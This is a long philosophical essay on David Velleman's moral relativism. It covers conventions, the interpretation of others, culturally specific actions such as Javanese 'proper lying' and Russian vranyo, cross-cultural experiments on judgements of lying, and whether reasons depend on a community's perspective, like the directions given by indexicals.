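| Share who raise their voices | Value to him of raising his voice | Value to him of going silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Now suppose that everyone has the newcomer's temperament and occasionally reconsiders which sign to use. If 70% of people raise their voices, the others do better by joining them, and p rises to 1. If only half do, the loud ones gradually go quiet, and p falls to 0. Both end points are stable because anyone who switched alone would do worse, dropping from 1 to 0.2 in the loud community and from 1.2 to 0 in the silent one. When p is exactly 0.6, nobody gains by switching, but a small shift in either direction will carry the community to the end point on that side.

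Neither sign is the correct way to show anger. The members of the silent community are slightly better off, because silence suits them, but someone in the loud community would still be foolish to show anger by going silent and expect others to understand. Which sign a community ends up with depends on how many people used it to begin with.

If making himself understood were worth only 0.1 to the newcomer, he would stay silent even where everyone else raised their voices, because the 0.2 he gains in comfort would outweigh it. Hobbies can be exceptions for a similar reason, since little depends on whether passers-by understand the bottle-cap collector's enthusiasm.

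The philosopher David Lewis analysed situations of this kind in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, he defines a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, but would have followed a different one if others had. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, a paper about his theory, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games and credits Lewis with beginning the study of games that members of a population play repeatedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about conventions agree that conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world determines them.

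Mores differ from many other conventions in what people gain by following them. Drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid collisions, and they would benefit from this even if they had no interest in one another's minds. In *How We Get Along*, Velleman says that people converge on ways of acting that others can recognize as the ways people make themselves understood. In the loud community, a raised voice conveys anger because everyone knows that people raise their voices to convey it.

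The illustration covers only signs of anger, but Velleman also wants to explain why people get angry about the same things. That is harder, because people cannot decide to be angry as they can decide to raise their voices, and they could always pretend to be angry. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, describes a view of emotion in Velleman's earlier book that would help. On this view, an emotion may start as a vague excitement and turn into disgust, for instance, if the person thinks disgust makes the most sense. Shared expectations could then shape the feeling itself. D'Arms also observes that people often adjust their real amusement to their company immediately and without noticing, and that pretending is less likely to help them get along.

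This makes it believable that people who spend time together come to laugh at the same jokes. Whether it also works for deeper attitudes is less obvious, since a pacifist who lives among warriors may learn when to cheer without coming to enjoy a battle.

### Understanding people who are different

The pacifist might also understand his neighbours perfectly well, since people often understand others whose attitudes they don't share. A vegetarian can see why her neighbour is pleased with his roast, and an atheist can tell that a blasphemous joke has upset his aunt. They only need to know what the other person cares about. If the members of a community all knew one another's attitudes, and knew that the others knew theirs, it seems they could interpret one another easily however much they differed. The fourth step of Velleman's argument would then fail, because people could make themselves understood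 without sharing others' beliefs and desires.

Davidson's account of charity tends to support this objection. Davidson sometimes wrote that interpreters should maximise agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this formula misleading. An interpreter looks for the most coherent story about what the speaker believes, using whatever she knows about his history and psychology. If this makes it likely that he believes something she thinks false, she should conclude that he does. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, point out that she aims to understand him, and can sometimes make sense of him as rational only by ascribing to him beliefs very different from her own. She assumes agreement where she lacks better evidence, so she has to assume less as she learns more about him.

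Velleman's best reply is that live interaction moves too fast for people to review each other's life histories. They have to start from a default, and they will misread anyone who departs from it, at least at first. They may later find out what he meant, but by then they may have walked away or hit him.

The work of the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, which Velleman quotes for another purpose, gives some support for this. Rosaldo's friends among the Ilongot of the Philippines often failed to turn up when they had arranged to meet her, and each time she was outraged. They offered no excuses and talked instead about gifts that might calm her down. Her anger worried them because they thought it dangerous, but they didn't think they had wronged her by breaking a commitment. Rosaldo understood this well enough to explain it in print, although she doesn't seem to have come to feel as they did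 about broken appointments. Her case supports both sides, since it shows that people can understand attitudes they don't share, and also that they may go on reacting by their own standards while the encounter lasts.

Still, people cope with the unexpected better than the reply suggests. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", Davidson argued that ordinary speech is full of slips, puns, invented words and unfinished sentences, and that hearers manage by continually adjusting their expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that shared linguistic conventions may help people to understand one another but can't be the basis of understanding. People can also correct mistakes as they go. *The emergence of social order in everyday interacting* (2023) counts the repair of mishearings and misunderstandings among the practices on which all human interaction rests.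 If others wrongly think someone is angry, he can usually just say that he is tired. They must be able to tell that he is serious, as Velleman points out, but for that they need to agree only on when people are serious.

The reply from speed is also weakest for the people Velleman is most concerned with. He defines a community as people who interact regularly, usually because they live together. They have years to learn that one neighbour laughs when nervous and another never takes offence. Strangers in a large city need a default much more. Velleman could answer that even neighbours can't keep track of everything about everyone, and that they can remember a few oddities only because they are alike in most other ways. This answer would fit his claim that eccentricities must form a thin layer. It is probably his strongest argument for resemblance, because it depends on how much people can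 remember, not only on how fast they have to respond.

But people can also save effort by sorting one another into kinds. In passages that Grilli quotes, Sacks himself says that people connect certain activities with certain categories of person, and that once they have placed someone in the right category, they need no further explanation of what he does. If a monk turns down meat on a fast day, the villagers understand him immediately, including those who would never fast. Grilli adds that the ordinary rules make allowances for children, artists and mystics, among others. This kind of interpretation is as quick as charity, and it works for people who are very different from their interpreters.

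Velleman allows that people can be ordinary in different ways. In his summary of Sacks, being ordinary means doing what people of some ordinary kind ordinarily do in one's situation, and his example of such a kind is a philosophy professor, like himself. But if people only need to be ordinary in this sense to be understood, his argument supports a more limited conclusion than he draws. People who live together have to share an understanding of which kinds of people there are and how each kind is likely to react, but they don't all have to admire or resent the same things. A monk and a soldier can live in one village for decades, each behaving as the other expects, and want entirely different lives. This matters because Velleman holds that people's reasons depend on the attitudes their community shares, and the monk and the soldier may not share enough attitudes to have the same reasons.

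## How communities differ in the actions open to their members

The monk and the soldier may share few attitudes, but both know what it is to fast, to take a vow and to challenge someone to a fight, so each can tell what the other is doing. In "Doables", a chapter of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman makes a separate argument about which types of action people share. A doable is a type of action that a community recognises and that its members can therefore set out to perform. Velleman argues that different communities have different doables, and concludes that they can't disagree morally because they have no common list of actions to disagree about.

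### Making actions

In Velleman's view, a man who raises his hand to bid at an auction starts with the description "bidding" and sets out to make it true of himself, leaving the movement to skills he need not think about. An onlooker starts with the movement, seeing an arm go up and wondering whether the man is bidding, waving or stretching. He couldn't have bid if nobody had ever thought of auctions, though he could still have raised his arm.

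People need concepts to observe things too, but Velleman thinks observation differs from action because the world may already be divided up in ways that some concepts fit better than others. If people class whales with fish, a biologist can tell them that they have missed something about whales. But a community without auctions hasn't missed anything, because there were no bids in the world to notice before people began to bid. Velleman remarks that people talk of "taking" an action as if they were picking an apple, when they are really making the action.

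Individuals occasionally invent new things to do, but nobody could invent a whole stock of actions alone. Velleman borrows the sociologist Ann Swidler's image of culture as a "toolkit" of ready-made pieces from which people put together what they do. People who have no concept of sightseeing can't choose to spend a free afternoon doing it, even if there are sights nearby.

This is convincing about bidding and sightseeing, but less so about running away or hitting someone, which people presumably did long before they had much of a culture. The philosopher Randall Dipert pointed out to Velleman that some categories of action, such as moving from place to place, must be universal. Velleman replies that every community has some actions in that category but need not have the category itself as an action. He mentions languages with a single verb for eating, drinking, smoking and kissing. But verbs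 are an uncertain guide to what people can set out to do, since speakers of these languages can presumably still intend to drink rather than to kiss.

### Why other people must know the same actions

Velleman thinks that people keep to the shared stock of actions mainly because they need others to understand what they are doing. He takes an example from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who argued in 1977 that a robot would have to know many standard routines to simulate an intelligent agent. Someone who knows only that restaurants serve food will have trouble getting a meal. She also has to know whether to wait for a table, that someone will bring a menu, and that she should order when the waiter comes back but leave dessert for later. The waiter must follow the same routine. If she has walked into a private dinner party by mistake, she will realise something is wrong as soon as the host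 holds out a hand in welcome.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of joint intentions explains why it isn't enough for each person to know the routine separately. According to Gilbert, two people intend to do something together only if each intends to do his part on condition that the other does too. This must also be what philosophers call common knowledge, meaning that both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

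Velleman finds such intentions even among strangers on a pavement. Each pedestrian intends to leave the others alone, provided that they have the same conditional intention towards him. If he knew that they would leave him alone whatever he did, he might be tempted to shelter under their umbrellas or jump into a taxi they had hailed. People show these intentions without speaking, by not staring, not standing too close and not following too closely. But they can know one another's intentions only if they all have the concepts of staring and following, and know that the others have them. Even a mugger needs his victim to understand that he is being mugged, because otherwise the victim won't hand over his wallet.

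Joint action seems to require some shared concepts, but they don't have to match exactly. Velleman illustrates this with the handshake, an example from the anthropologist Edwin Ardener. In English, the hand ends at the wrist, but the Ibo of south-eastern Nigeria use the word *aka*, usually translated as "hand", for everything from the fingers to just below the shoulder. An English speaker thinks of shaking hands and gripping an arm as two different greetings, but to an Ibo they are cooler and warmer versions of the same one. An Ibo may therefore find an English handshake cold, much as an English person would if someone offered her two fingers to shake. The two misjudge each other's warmth, but they have still greeted each other. They could also easily agree that one of them had broken a thumb, even though they divide the arm differently.

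### Promises, hearsay and lies

Most of Velleman's evidence concerns things people do by speaking. He chose speech partly because basic acts such as asserting and promising can seem the same everywhere. The philosopher John Searle held that there are exactly five basic ways of using language: to say how things are, to get others to do things, to commit oneself, to express feelings, and to bring something about by declaring it.

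Michelle Rosaldo, whose Ilongot friends failed to meet her as arranged, argued that the Ilongot have no clear equivalent of promising. They have oaths, in which a speaker names a calamity that should befall him if he doesn't do as he says. Others can count on him because he has given himself a strong reason to follow through, but he has not made a commitment to them.

Some languages also have evidentials, grammatical markers of how the speaker knows something. In Cuzco Quechua, which the linguist Martina Faller studied, the ending *-si* marks a statement as hearsay. A speaker can use it to say that a man is out hunting and then add, without contradicting herself, that she knows he isn't, whereas an English speaker who said "He may be out hunting, but I know he isn't" would contradict herself. Velleman concludes that the Quechua speaker presents a claim without vouching for its truth or even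 its possibility, and that this act fits nothing on Searle's list.

In Matses, an Amazonian language that David Fleck described, speakers must use evidentials in every past-tense statement, and they use the past tense for anyone who is absent. If someone asks a man how many wives he has while his wives are absent, his answer translates roughly as "There were two (last time I checked)". In Velleman's view, speakers of languages with compulsory evidentials cannot simply assert that something is so, as English speakers constantly do.

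He spends most time on ways of saying what isn't true:

- Among the Mopan Maya, the anthropologist Eve Danziger found only one word that bilingual speakers would translate as "lying". This word, *tus*, condemns a false statement whether or not the speaker knew that it was false, and even if he was only repeating what someone else had said.
- The Javanese told the anthropologist Clifford Geertz about *étok-étok*, or "proper lying". If you had seen a man leave and his son asked you where he had gone, you would say that you didn't know. Geertz asked why, and his informant said that you don't need a reason. Americans feel that they need an excuse for a white lie, but in Java, Geertz thought, people tell the truth in small matters only if they have some reason to.
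- Russians distinguish *lozh*, an outright lie, from *vranyo*. The British writer Ronald Hingley once heard a Russian visitor give a detailed account of the adventures of an émigré's son. The host was a close friend of the family and knew that every word was false, but he kept a straight face. Someone who tells *vranyo* doesn't quite expect people to believe him. He does expect them not to expose him, and would like them to enjoy the performance.

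Velleman argues that these practices affect the actions around them, so they are more than extra practices that English speakers happen to lack. If Russians have two ordinary ways of being untruthful where English speakers have one, then what English speakers call lying is not quite the same action as either.

Velleman draws these cases from other people's fieldwork and anecdotes, some of them decades old, and Hingley's book, *The Russian Mind* (1977), generalises about a whole nation. The cases also differ in what they show. The Quechua ending lets people do something that is hard to do in English, but *tus* shows only how the Mopan classify false statements and assign blame for them. A Mopan speaker may still be able to set out to deceive a neighbour.

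### From different actions to no disagreement

Velleman's argument from doables to relativism has this form:

1. A moral disagreement is a disagreement about what people may or may not do.
2. People can disagree about what may be done only if they share a stock of actions.
3. Different communities have different stocks of actions, and there is no neutral stock from which they all choose.
4. Therefore different communities do not give conflicting answers to the same questions about what may be done, and the question which of them is right is moot.

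Velleman grants that people can understand foreign actions, and that anthropologists have made *étok-étok* perfectly intelligible. The difficulty concerns alternatives, and he explains it with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man prefers sightseeing to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to sightseeing. His preferences are circular, which seems irrational, but they make sense if he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have climbed a mountain, and not when he could only have gone sightseeing. Staying at home is then two options, depending on what he passes up.

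Velleman infers that telling the truth where *vranyo* is available may differ in a relevant way from telling the truth where it isn't. An English speaker who says that the Javanese ought to tell the truth is comparing *étok-étok* with an alternative from her own community. To judge it fairly, she would have to compare it with the other things a Javanese could say. But then, according to Velleman, she would be disagreeing "as one Javanese with another", and she might well choose *étok-étok* herself.

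It is hard to see why the visitor would have to speak as a Javanese. Absolutists already accept that the right thing to do depends on the circumstances, which include the available alternatives. Once she has learned what else the neighbour might have said, the visitor can still ask whether his answer harmed the boy who was looking for his father. She will probably decide that it didn't, and she can reach that verdict without giving up her own standards.

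### Why Velleman avoids faultless disagreement

Relativists who believe in faultless disagreement would describe the situation differently. In the version Kauppinen attributes to John MacFarlane, one person can affirm that eating animals is wrong, another can deny the same claim, and both can be right, because its truth depends on the circumstances from which one assesses it.

Velleman thinks faultless disagreement is impossible, and he also argues that a relativist doesn't need it. If the question of which of two moralities is right is moot, then nobody can decide between them and, as he puts it in his introduction, both remain standing. He adds that faultless disagreement requires all communities to answer the same list of questions. This would already be a kind of universalism, since they would agree on how to think about how to live, even if they reached different conclusions. Velleman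 believes that communities are "more foreign to one another than that".

Velleman's approach has the advantage of leaving the ordinary notion of truth alone. But he acknowledges that if communities aren't answering the same questions, he has to explain why they have different moralities rather than just different interests, as chess players and gardeners do. He answers that the communities' mores share general themes without sharing any particular question. A nihilist could also agree that the question of which morality is right is moot, so the argument doesn't show that any morality binds anybody.

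The argument also doesn't fit Velleman's own example of female circumcision. The Kikuyu and the Mbuti are talking about the same practice, so the lack of a shared action isn't what keeps their claims from contradicting each other.

### Misleading someone for gain

Kauppinen accepts that it would be foolish for outsiders to praise or condemn *vranyo*. But he asks whether a Russian, Arabic or Javanese speaker can't also deliberately mislead someone to gain an advantage. If so, a universal principle could forbid doing that without mentioning lying. The principle might cover only some cases of *lozh* and some of *vranyo*. It would have to be fairly abstract, and discovering exactly where two communities disagree might take some work, but this should be possible, since Velleman says that people can understand one another's concepts.

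Velleman could reply that a norm can guide people only if it concerns actions they might set out to do. This wouldn't help him much here, because swindlers do set out to mislead people for gain. The reply is also doubtful in general, because people can apply a norm to an action under a description they didn't have in mind when they chose it. A cook who adds ground peanuts to a sauce may only mean to thicken it. If someone tells her that a guest is allergic, she can see that she would be poisoning him and that she mustn't, although poisoning was never among the options she was considering.

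Some linguists also doubt that communities differ as deeply as Velleman supposes. Elinor Ochs Keenan reported that people in Madagascar deliberately give less information than they could. Asked where someone is, they may say "in the market or at home" even when they know which. Keenan took this as evidence against the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that speakers everywhere generally try to be as informative as the conversation requires. Kai von Fintel and Lisa Matthewson dispute her conclusion in "Universals in Semantics" (2008). Eve Sweetser argued in 1987 that there is a universal core concept of lying. Velleman mentions both objections in his notes but says little against them except that Sweetser's evidence comes from a fairly narrow range of cultures.

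Velleman cites in his favour the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who holds that English words such as "question" and "command" stand for concepts specific to English. NSM Approach, a website about her method of analysing meaning, likewise calls it a myth that every language has an equivalent of "lie". In Bislama, an English-based creole of Melanesia, the nearest verb is *giaman*, which refers to something common and sometimes even necessary. But Wierzbicka also believes that all languages share a set of simpler concepts. According to the abstract of her "Russian cultural scripts" (2002) on NSM Approach, one can use these concepts to state a community's norms from its members' point of view and still make them intelligible to outsiders. If she is right, "lie" may be a local concept even though people everywhere can say what a particular liar did and ask whether it was wrong.

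### Experiments on lying

Researchers have tested how far the concept of lying varies by describing what someone said and asking people in different countries whether that person lied. The clearest evidence of a local concept comes from experiments in Shuar and Achuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon, which Erut (2021) describes in *Lying*, an anthropology dissertation. In one story, a doctor examines a girl carefully and tells her parents that she will die within six months, but a year later she is still alive. In another, a man named Carl promises to attend a meeting, but a flooded river stops him. Erut estimated the probability that a Shuar or Achuar participant would say the doctor lied at about 0.90, compared with 0.30 for Carl.

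Erut also gave versions of these stories to 1,950 people in thirteen other populations, including other Ecuadorians, and none made a significant distinction between the two cases. Among the Shuar and Achuar, judgments depended on whether the speaker had made a prediction or a commitment. The accuracy of the doctor's tests, the seriousness of the outcome and the speaker's expertise made no clear difference. Erut tentatively suggests that the Shuar and Achuar think some people can know the future, for instance through visions, and that nobody should state as fact what they don't know.

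This is the kind of variation Velleman describes. An American who says the doctor didn't lie and an Achuar who says he did may agree about everything that happened, including that the doctor meant well. But they can both still ask the moral question of whether doctors should make such confident predictions. The Shuar language also has separate words for lying and deceiving, so its speakers can distinguish the doctor from a swindler.

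Another study in the dissertation, which ran from 2019 to 2021, bears more directly on Kauppinen's objection. In it, 1,307 people from ten countries, speaking eleven languages, read eight short stories. The stories differed in whether a speaker's statement was true, whether he believed it, and whether he meant to deceive. In one, Moe has eaten a cake and blames the dog. Participants rated how far they agreed that the speaker had lied, and that he had done something bad. The table gives Erut's estimates, for all populations together, of how strongly each feature raised agreement, on a log-odds scale where zero means no effect.

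| Feature of the story | Effect on "lied" | Effect on "did something bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker meant to deceive | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| The statement was false | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| The speaker believed it was false | 1.16 | −0.06 |

The relative weight of the three features in judging whether someone "lied" varied from place to place. In China, South Korea, Peru and the United States they counted about equally, while in Morocco and Ukraine some clearly counted more than others. Judgements of badness varied much less. In ten of the eleven populations that Erut compared, the intention to deceive clearly mattered most, while among isiZulu speakers in South Africa the falsity of the statement mattered nearly as much. People in these countries seem to differ somewhat in what they count as lying but mostly condemn the same thing, which is close to what Kauppinen would expect.

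The study used only one story for each combination of features, which is an important weakness because it makes the effects of the features hard to separate from those of other details. For example, in the story where the speaker says something he knows is false but does not mean to deceive, he is a guest thanking his hostess for a dull party. People may have excused him because he was being polite.

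Other studies also find both differences and similarities. Ahmad Adha repeated a 1981 American study with Indonesian speakers and concluded that they care most about whether a statement is false, whereas the Americans had cared most about whether the speaker believed it. Erut points out that earlier studies of this type ranked the features by average scores without testing whether the differences between them were statistically reliable.

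*Lying* and Adha's work concern statements that may be false, but two other studies looked at people who deceive without saying anything literally false. *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people from the United Kingdom with 233 Russians, about three-fifths from a Moscow university and the rest mostly living in the West. In one story, Emma buys a house with money from her late mother and then wins the lottery. When an acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, Emma says that last year she won the lottery and bought the place.

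All the groups mostly judged such answers to be lies and morally bad. The Russians condemned them slightly less, and those in Moscow were slightly less inclined to call them lies. This answers Kauppinen's question about whether Russians recognise deliberate deception. It doesn't test what Velleman says about *vranyo*, because the researchers asked only about the verb *solgat'*, "to lie". *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* reports a similar experiment with 3,660 people in ten countries, including Chile, China, Israel and Japan. The results were again very similar in all of them.

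These experiments count against the claim that people need identical concepts of lying to judge the same deception. They can't show that all communities have the same stock of actions, because participants judge a story someone else wrote, and most of them live in large modern societies, unlike the Mopan or the Ilongot.

### If only some actions are local

The evidence fits a weaker claim than Velleman's, namely that some actions exist only in certain communities while others are available everywhere. *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, a paper on children's judgements about lies, similarly divides lying into an intentional part, the attempt to change what others believe, and a conventional part, which varies with culture and determines which lies are socially acceptable.

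On the weaker claim, Velleman is still right about many cases. A visitor who calls *étok-étok* dishonest has probably misunderstood it, and someone who accuses an Ilongot friend of breaking a promise may be wrong because the friend never made one. Absolutists therefore have to be careful how they word their principles. "Keep your promises" may not apply to people who don't make promises. But "don't let people down after leading them to rely on you" might, and Rosaldo and her friends could disagree about that principle, because they all knew that she had waited and nobody came.

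Velleman's choice of examples also makes local actions seem more typical than they are. A speech act succeeds only if the hearer recognises it, so nobody can use a Quechua evidential with someone who doesn't know Quechua. Velleman says that people need this kind of recognition for most of what they do. But people can kill, injure or rob someone without this recognition, as poisoners and pickpockets do, and these are among the most important actions for a morality to deal with. Communities may classify killings differently, for instance as murder, execution or sacrifice, but they can all see that someone has died and ask whether it was right to kill him.

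The argument from doables therefore can't support relativism about the most serious moral questions. Velleman doesn't rest his whole case on it, and he describes a different obstacle to moral disagreement as "more profound". He thinks that even if two communities recognise the same killing, they may not have the same reasons for or against it, because reasons depend on a perspective.

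## How a shared way of life gives its members reasons

Velleman explains how reasons can depend on a perspective by comparing them with directions. He takes the key idea from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter, until he realised he was the shopper he was trying to catch. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

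"I" is an indexical, like "here", "now" and "us", because what it refers to depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argues that he can't replace it with another expression for himself and still explain why he stopped. If he had only come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have had no reason to look in his own cart unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical again. Two lost campers could agree on every sentence in their guidebook and still set off in different directions because they disagree about where they are.

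### Directions to Washington Square

Velleman imagines walking down Fifth Avenue in New York at noon on New Year's Day 2020 and asking a stranger the way to Washington Square. The stranger answers, "It's straight ahead." This states the fact that Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on New Year's Day 2020, but if the stranger had put it that way, it would have helped Velleman only if he knew who he was and what time it was. "Straight ahead" would guide him even if he thought he was the novelist Edith Wharton and the year was 1920, because the context settles which person and time it concerns.

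In a later chapter, Velleman applies the idea to a local requirement. He invents two isolated towns. People speak only Spanish in Quintopino and only English in Podunk. When a visitor to Quintopino tries to start a conversation in English, a local replies with the one English sentence he knows, "We speak Spanish here". He is telling her to go on in Spanish. "They speak Spanish in Quintopino" states the same fact, and people in Podunk can say it just as truly. But this second sentence will guide her only if she knows she is in Quintopino.

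The local's remark also guides the visitor only if she wants people there to understand her. Velleman thinks this is more than a wish she happens to have, because language is for communication. A couple may speak Spanish so that their children won't understand, but such exceptions depend on the general rule. The visitor takes on the aim of being understood by speaking at all, and that aim requires Spanish in Quintopino and English in Podunk. The requirement is local, but it doesn't depend on the locals' disapproval. Velleman wants to show that moral requirements are local in the same way, and that acting, like speaking, has an aim that leads people to do as those around them do.

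### "Wrong" as "wrong for us"

If "wrong" means "wrong for us", a speaker's community determines what the word refers to, just as her position determines what "straight ahead" refers to. Suppose a Sherpa judge says that flogging stubborn litigants is permissible, and an ethnographer writes that it is permissible among the Sherpas. According to Velleman, they state the same fact, but only the judge states it in a way that can guide anyone, and it can guide only members of his community.

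This is how Velleman tries to escape the relativist's dilemma between nihilism and absolutism. He can agree with Boghossian that statements about what a particular moral code forbids have no normative force, but he attributes this to how they present the facts. "Washington Square is straight ahead for someone heading south on Fifth Avenue" doesn't guide anyone either, but that doesn't mean there are no directions to Washington Square.

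The reply shows that one statement of a fact can have force while another lacks it, but it doesn't yet show that "wrong" has the right kind of force. When villagers say "She's a witch", their words also guide them, perhaps to cross the road, and a nihilist will say that moral talk guides people in the same way. Directions differ from talk of witches because some directions actually lead to the square. Velleman therefore needs to find something about life in a community that gives its members real reasons and makes it correct for them to call certain things wrong.

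### Complete reasons

Velleman asks whether the same facts could give members of different communities reasons to do different things. He means complete reasons, which are sets of facts that count for or against something without any further assumption. If the reasons were incomplete, an unstated fact might explain the difference between the communities.

His example concerns shelter. Suppose that an Mbuti who needs shelter has reason to build a lean-to, and a Kikuyu who needs shelter has reason to build a hut. One could describe this in three ways:

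- Membership is part of the reason. Needing shelter and being an Mbuti is a reason to build a lean-to, and needing shelter and being a Kikuyu is a reason to build a hut.
- Membership is part of the action. Needing shelter is a reason to build a lean-to if one is an Mbuti and a hut if one is a Kikuyu.
- Membership determines what counts as a reason for what. Needing shelter is by itself a complete reason for an Mbuti to build a lean-to, and by itself a complete reason for a Kikuyu to build a hut.

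An absolutist can accept either of the first two descriptions, since each gives a single rule that holds in both communities. Even among the Mbuti, being a homeless Kikuyu would count as a reason to build a hut, although nobody there would ever be in that position. The only relativist description is the one on which membership determines what counts as a reason. In practice, the climate or the available materials might explain why the two peoples build differently, so we have to suppose that all such facts are the same for both.

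If one person is an Mbuti and the other isn't, it may seem that the facts can never be quite the same for both. Boghossian would count the difference as one more circumstance. Velleman has to reply that membership can affect what people have reason to do without being one of their reasons.

An ordinary case shows that the distinction makes sense. If someone asks why she should drive on the left, "everyone here does" is a good answer, because what other drivers do is one of her reasons. If she asks why she should admire a certain doctor, the same answer is poor, and "he stayed with his patients through the epidemic" is a good one. His courage could still count as a reason only because of how people there live. "We speak Spanish here" is closer to the driving case, since it tells the visitor what other people do. So it illustrates how guidance can be indexical, but not how a community can affect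 reasons without being mentioned in them.

To explain how a shared way of life gives its members reasons, Velleman needs an account of what it is for a consideration to count in favour of something. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think no such account is possible. A relativist who agreed with them could only say that the same need for shelter happens to favour lean-tos in one place and huts in another. Velleman also can't say that each community has its own method of reasoning, because these methods would just be more local customs, and people could ask why they should follow them. He concludes that the relation between reasons and what they are reasons for must be the same everywhere, but sensitive to differences between communities.

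### Weight, down and Earth

People often speak of reasons as having weight. Velleman takes the image seriously because weight comes from one force that pulls things in different directions in different places. A rock on Earth is heavy, meaning that it tends to accelerate downwards. But "down" is an indexical. It picks out nearly opposite directions in Nepal and Peru, and no direction in outer space, far from any large body.

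| Gravity | Reasons |
|---|---|
| A rock | A consideration, such as someone's being a scholar |
| The rock's weight | The consideration's force as a reason |
| Down, the direction in which the rock tends to fall | "To be adopted", the status of the action or attitude that the consideration favours |
| Gravity | The drive toward sociality, which requires people to understand one another |
| Earth | Dealings with other members of one's community, and the shared ways of thinking, feeling and acting that make these possible |
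| Weightlessness in outer space | The absence of any reasons where the drive is absent |

A direction counts as down because gravity pulls things that way, not the other way round. Similarly, Velleman thinks, attitudes and actions are the right ones for a community's members to adopt because the drive, given how people in the community live, draws members towards them.

The analogy also distinguishes three kinds of guidance for a person deciding whether to let go of a rock. Being told that rocks accelerate towards the Earth doesn't help him unless he knows that he is on Earth. Being told that rocks are heavy helps him more. Velleman says that the person gets the most immediate guidance from feeling the rock's weight in his hand. Velleman compares this to considering a reason while living in the community where it has weight.

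This agrees with how Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, explains his earlier paper. He says he meant only that indexicals convey information that other expressions for the same thing don't. He didn't mean, as some readers had thought, that people need something like an inner word "now" or "I" before they can act. A man who sees a full mug of beer in front of him can reach out and drink it without any indexical in his mind. Velleman likewise doesn't need to claim that people think "wrong for us" whenever a reason moves them.

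The comparison doesn't prove that reasons work like this. It also leaves out that people can feel pulled to do something without having any reason to do it, as an insomniac may feel compelled to check the door for the fifth time. Velleman therefore has to show why this particular drive gives people reasons as well as moving them. He tries to do so by looking at how people justify what they admire.

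### Admiring scholars in Greenwich Village

Velleman first imagines a community that admires people for being rich. If its members say of a millionaire, "That's the sort of person we admire", they are calling her admirable. Someone may object that the rich aren't really admirable, and point to rich people the others don't admire and poor people they do. Or he may say that the whole community admires the wrong sort of person. The others can then ask him what makes the rich uninteresting, or undesirable as role models, and his answers will raise further questions about what people find interesting or want in a role model.

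According to Velleman, this questioning has to end in attitudes that are in some way ordinary, or the attempted justification "will fall flat". A dissenter can say, "Hell, I just don't admire her", without connecting his attitude to anyone else's, but then he hasn't justified it. Velleman accepts a view he finds in John Stuart Mill, that the only reasons to value a thing are features it shares with other things that people value.

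Velleman then turns to his own community, Greenwich Village in New York, where people admire the philosophers Hannah Arendt and Elizabeth Anscombe for being widely cited scholars. He grants that "we admire scholars" is no reason to admire them, but he takes it to be the frame of reference within which being a scholar is a reason. From inside the community, the fact that people ordinarily admire someone has "no more weight than the Earth has on Earth". He compares this to directions. "Straight ahead" is a complete direction for someone heading south on Fifth Avenue, and adding that qualification wouldn't make it more complete. Similarly, "She's a widely cited scholar" gives a Villager a complete reason, and information about what Villagers admire would only detract from it.

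A critic could say that people's admiration is at best evidence that scholars are admirable, and doesn't make them so. Velleman asks why, if scholars were admirable regardless of what anyone admired, people within each community would largely agree on whom to admire while communities differ. Villagers can hardly claim that scholars are admirable everywhere and popular televangelists nowhere. Velleman also rejects the conclusion that nobody has reason to admire anyone. He thinks the relativist's explanation is the best available because it accounts for both the agreement and the differences and leaves people with real reasons.

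But this pattern also occurs where relativism is clearly false. For centuries, how people treated a fever varied by region because they learned remedies from their neighbours, and those remedies could still be useless. People may learn whom to admire in the same way and be equally mistaken. Velleman would say that patients recover or die whatever anybody thinks, and that no such test exists for admiration. That is a real difference, but an absolutist won't accept that a question has only local answers just because it is hard to settle.

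Velleman has another argument that relies less on this pattern. People interpret what someone does and feels by considering her reasons, so whatever makes her responsive to reasons must make her responsive to the same considerations that others use to interpret her. Velleman says that these considerations are reasons because people use them in interpretation, and again offers this as the best explanation of why communities differ. An opponent will say that people use them in interpretation because they are already reasons. The link between reasons and interpretation is compatible with either view, so Velleman's case still depends on how well he can explain the differences between communities.

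### Universal norms can guide people too

Kauppinen accepts that guidance has to be indexical in one respect, because a person guided by a norm must get from it to the thought "I ought to do this". But she can reach that thought from a norm she takes to hold for everyone, so the need for "I" doesn't show that the norm is about "us". He also doubts that leaving the community unnamed makes any difference, since he has known Finns who were guided by the explicit statement "A Finn doesn't lie".

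Velleman largely concedes this in the chapter he added in 2015, where he says that even an absolutist must move from "One may not lie" to "I may not lie" before the norm can guide him. The two sides disagree about the order of explanation. The absolutist thinks I am forbidden to lie because lying is wrong, whereas the relativist thinks lying is wrong because it is forbidden from my perspective and from yours. The relativist must also think that people with different perspectives could have different reasons even in identical circumstances.

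The concession weakens Velleman's claim in the earlier chapter that reasons, like directions, cannot be independent of every perspective. Washington Square lies at the southern end of Fifth Avenue for everyone, and people can each work out their own route from that fact. An absolutist can say that everyone similarly works out what to do from the same moral truths.

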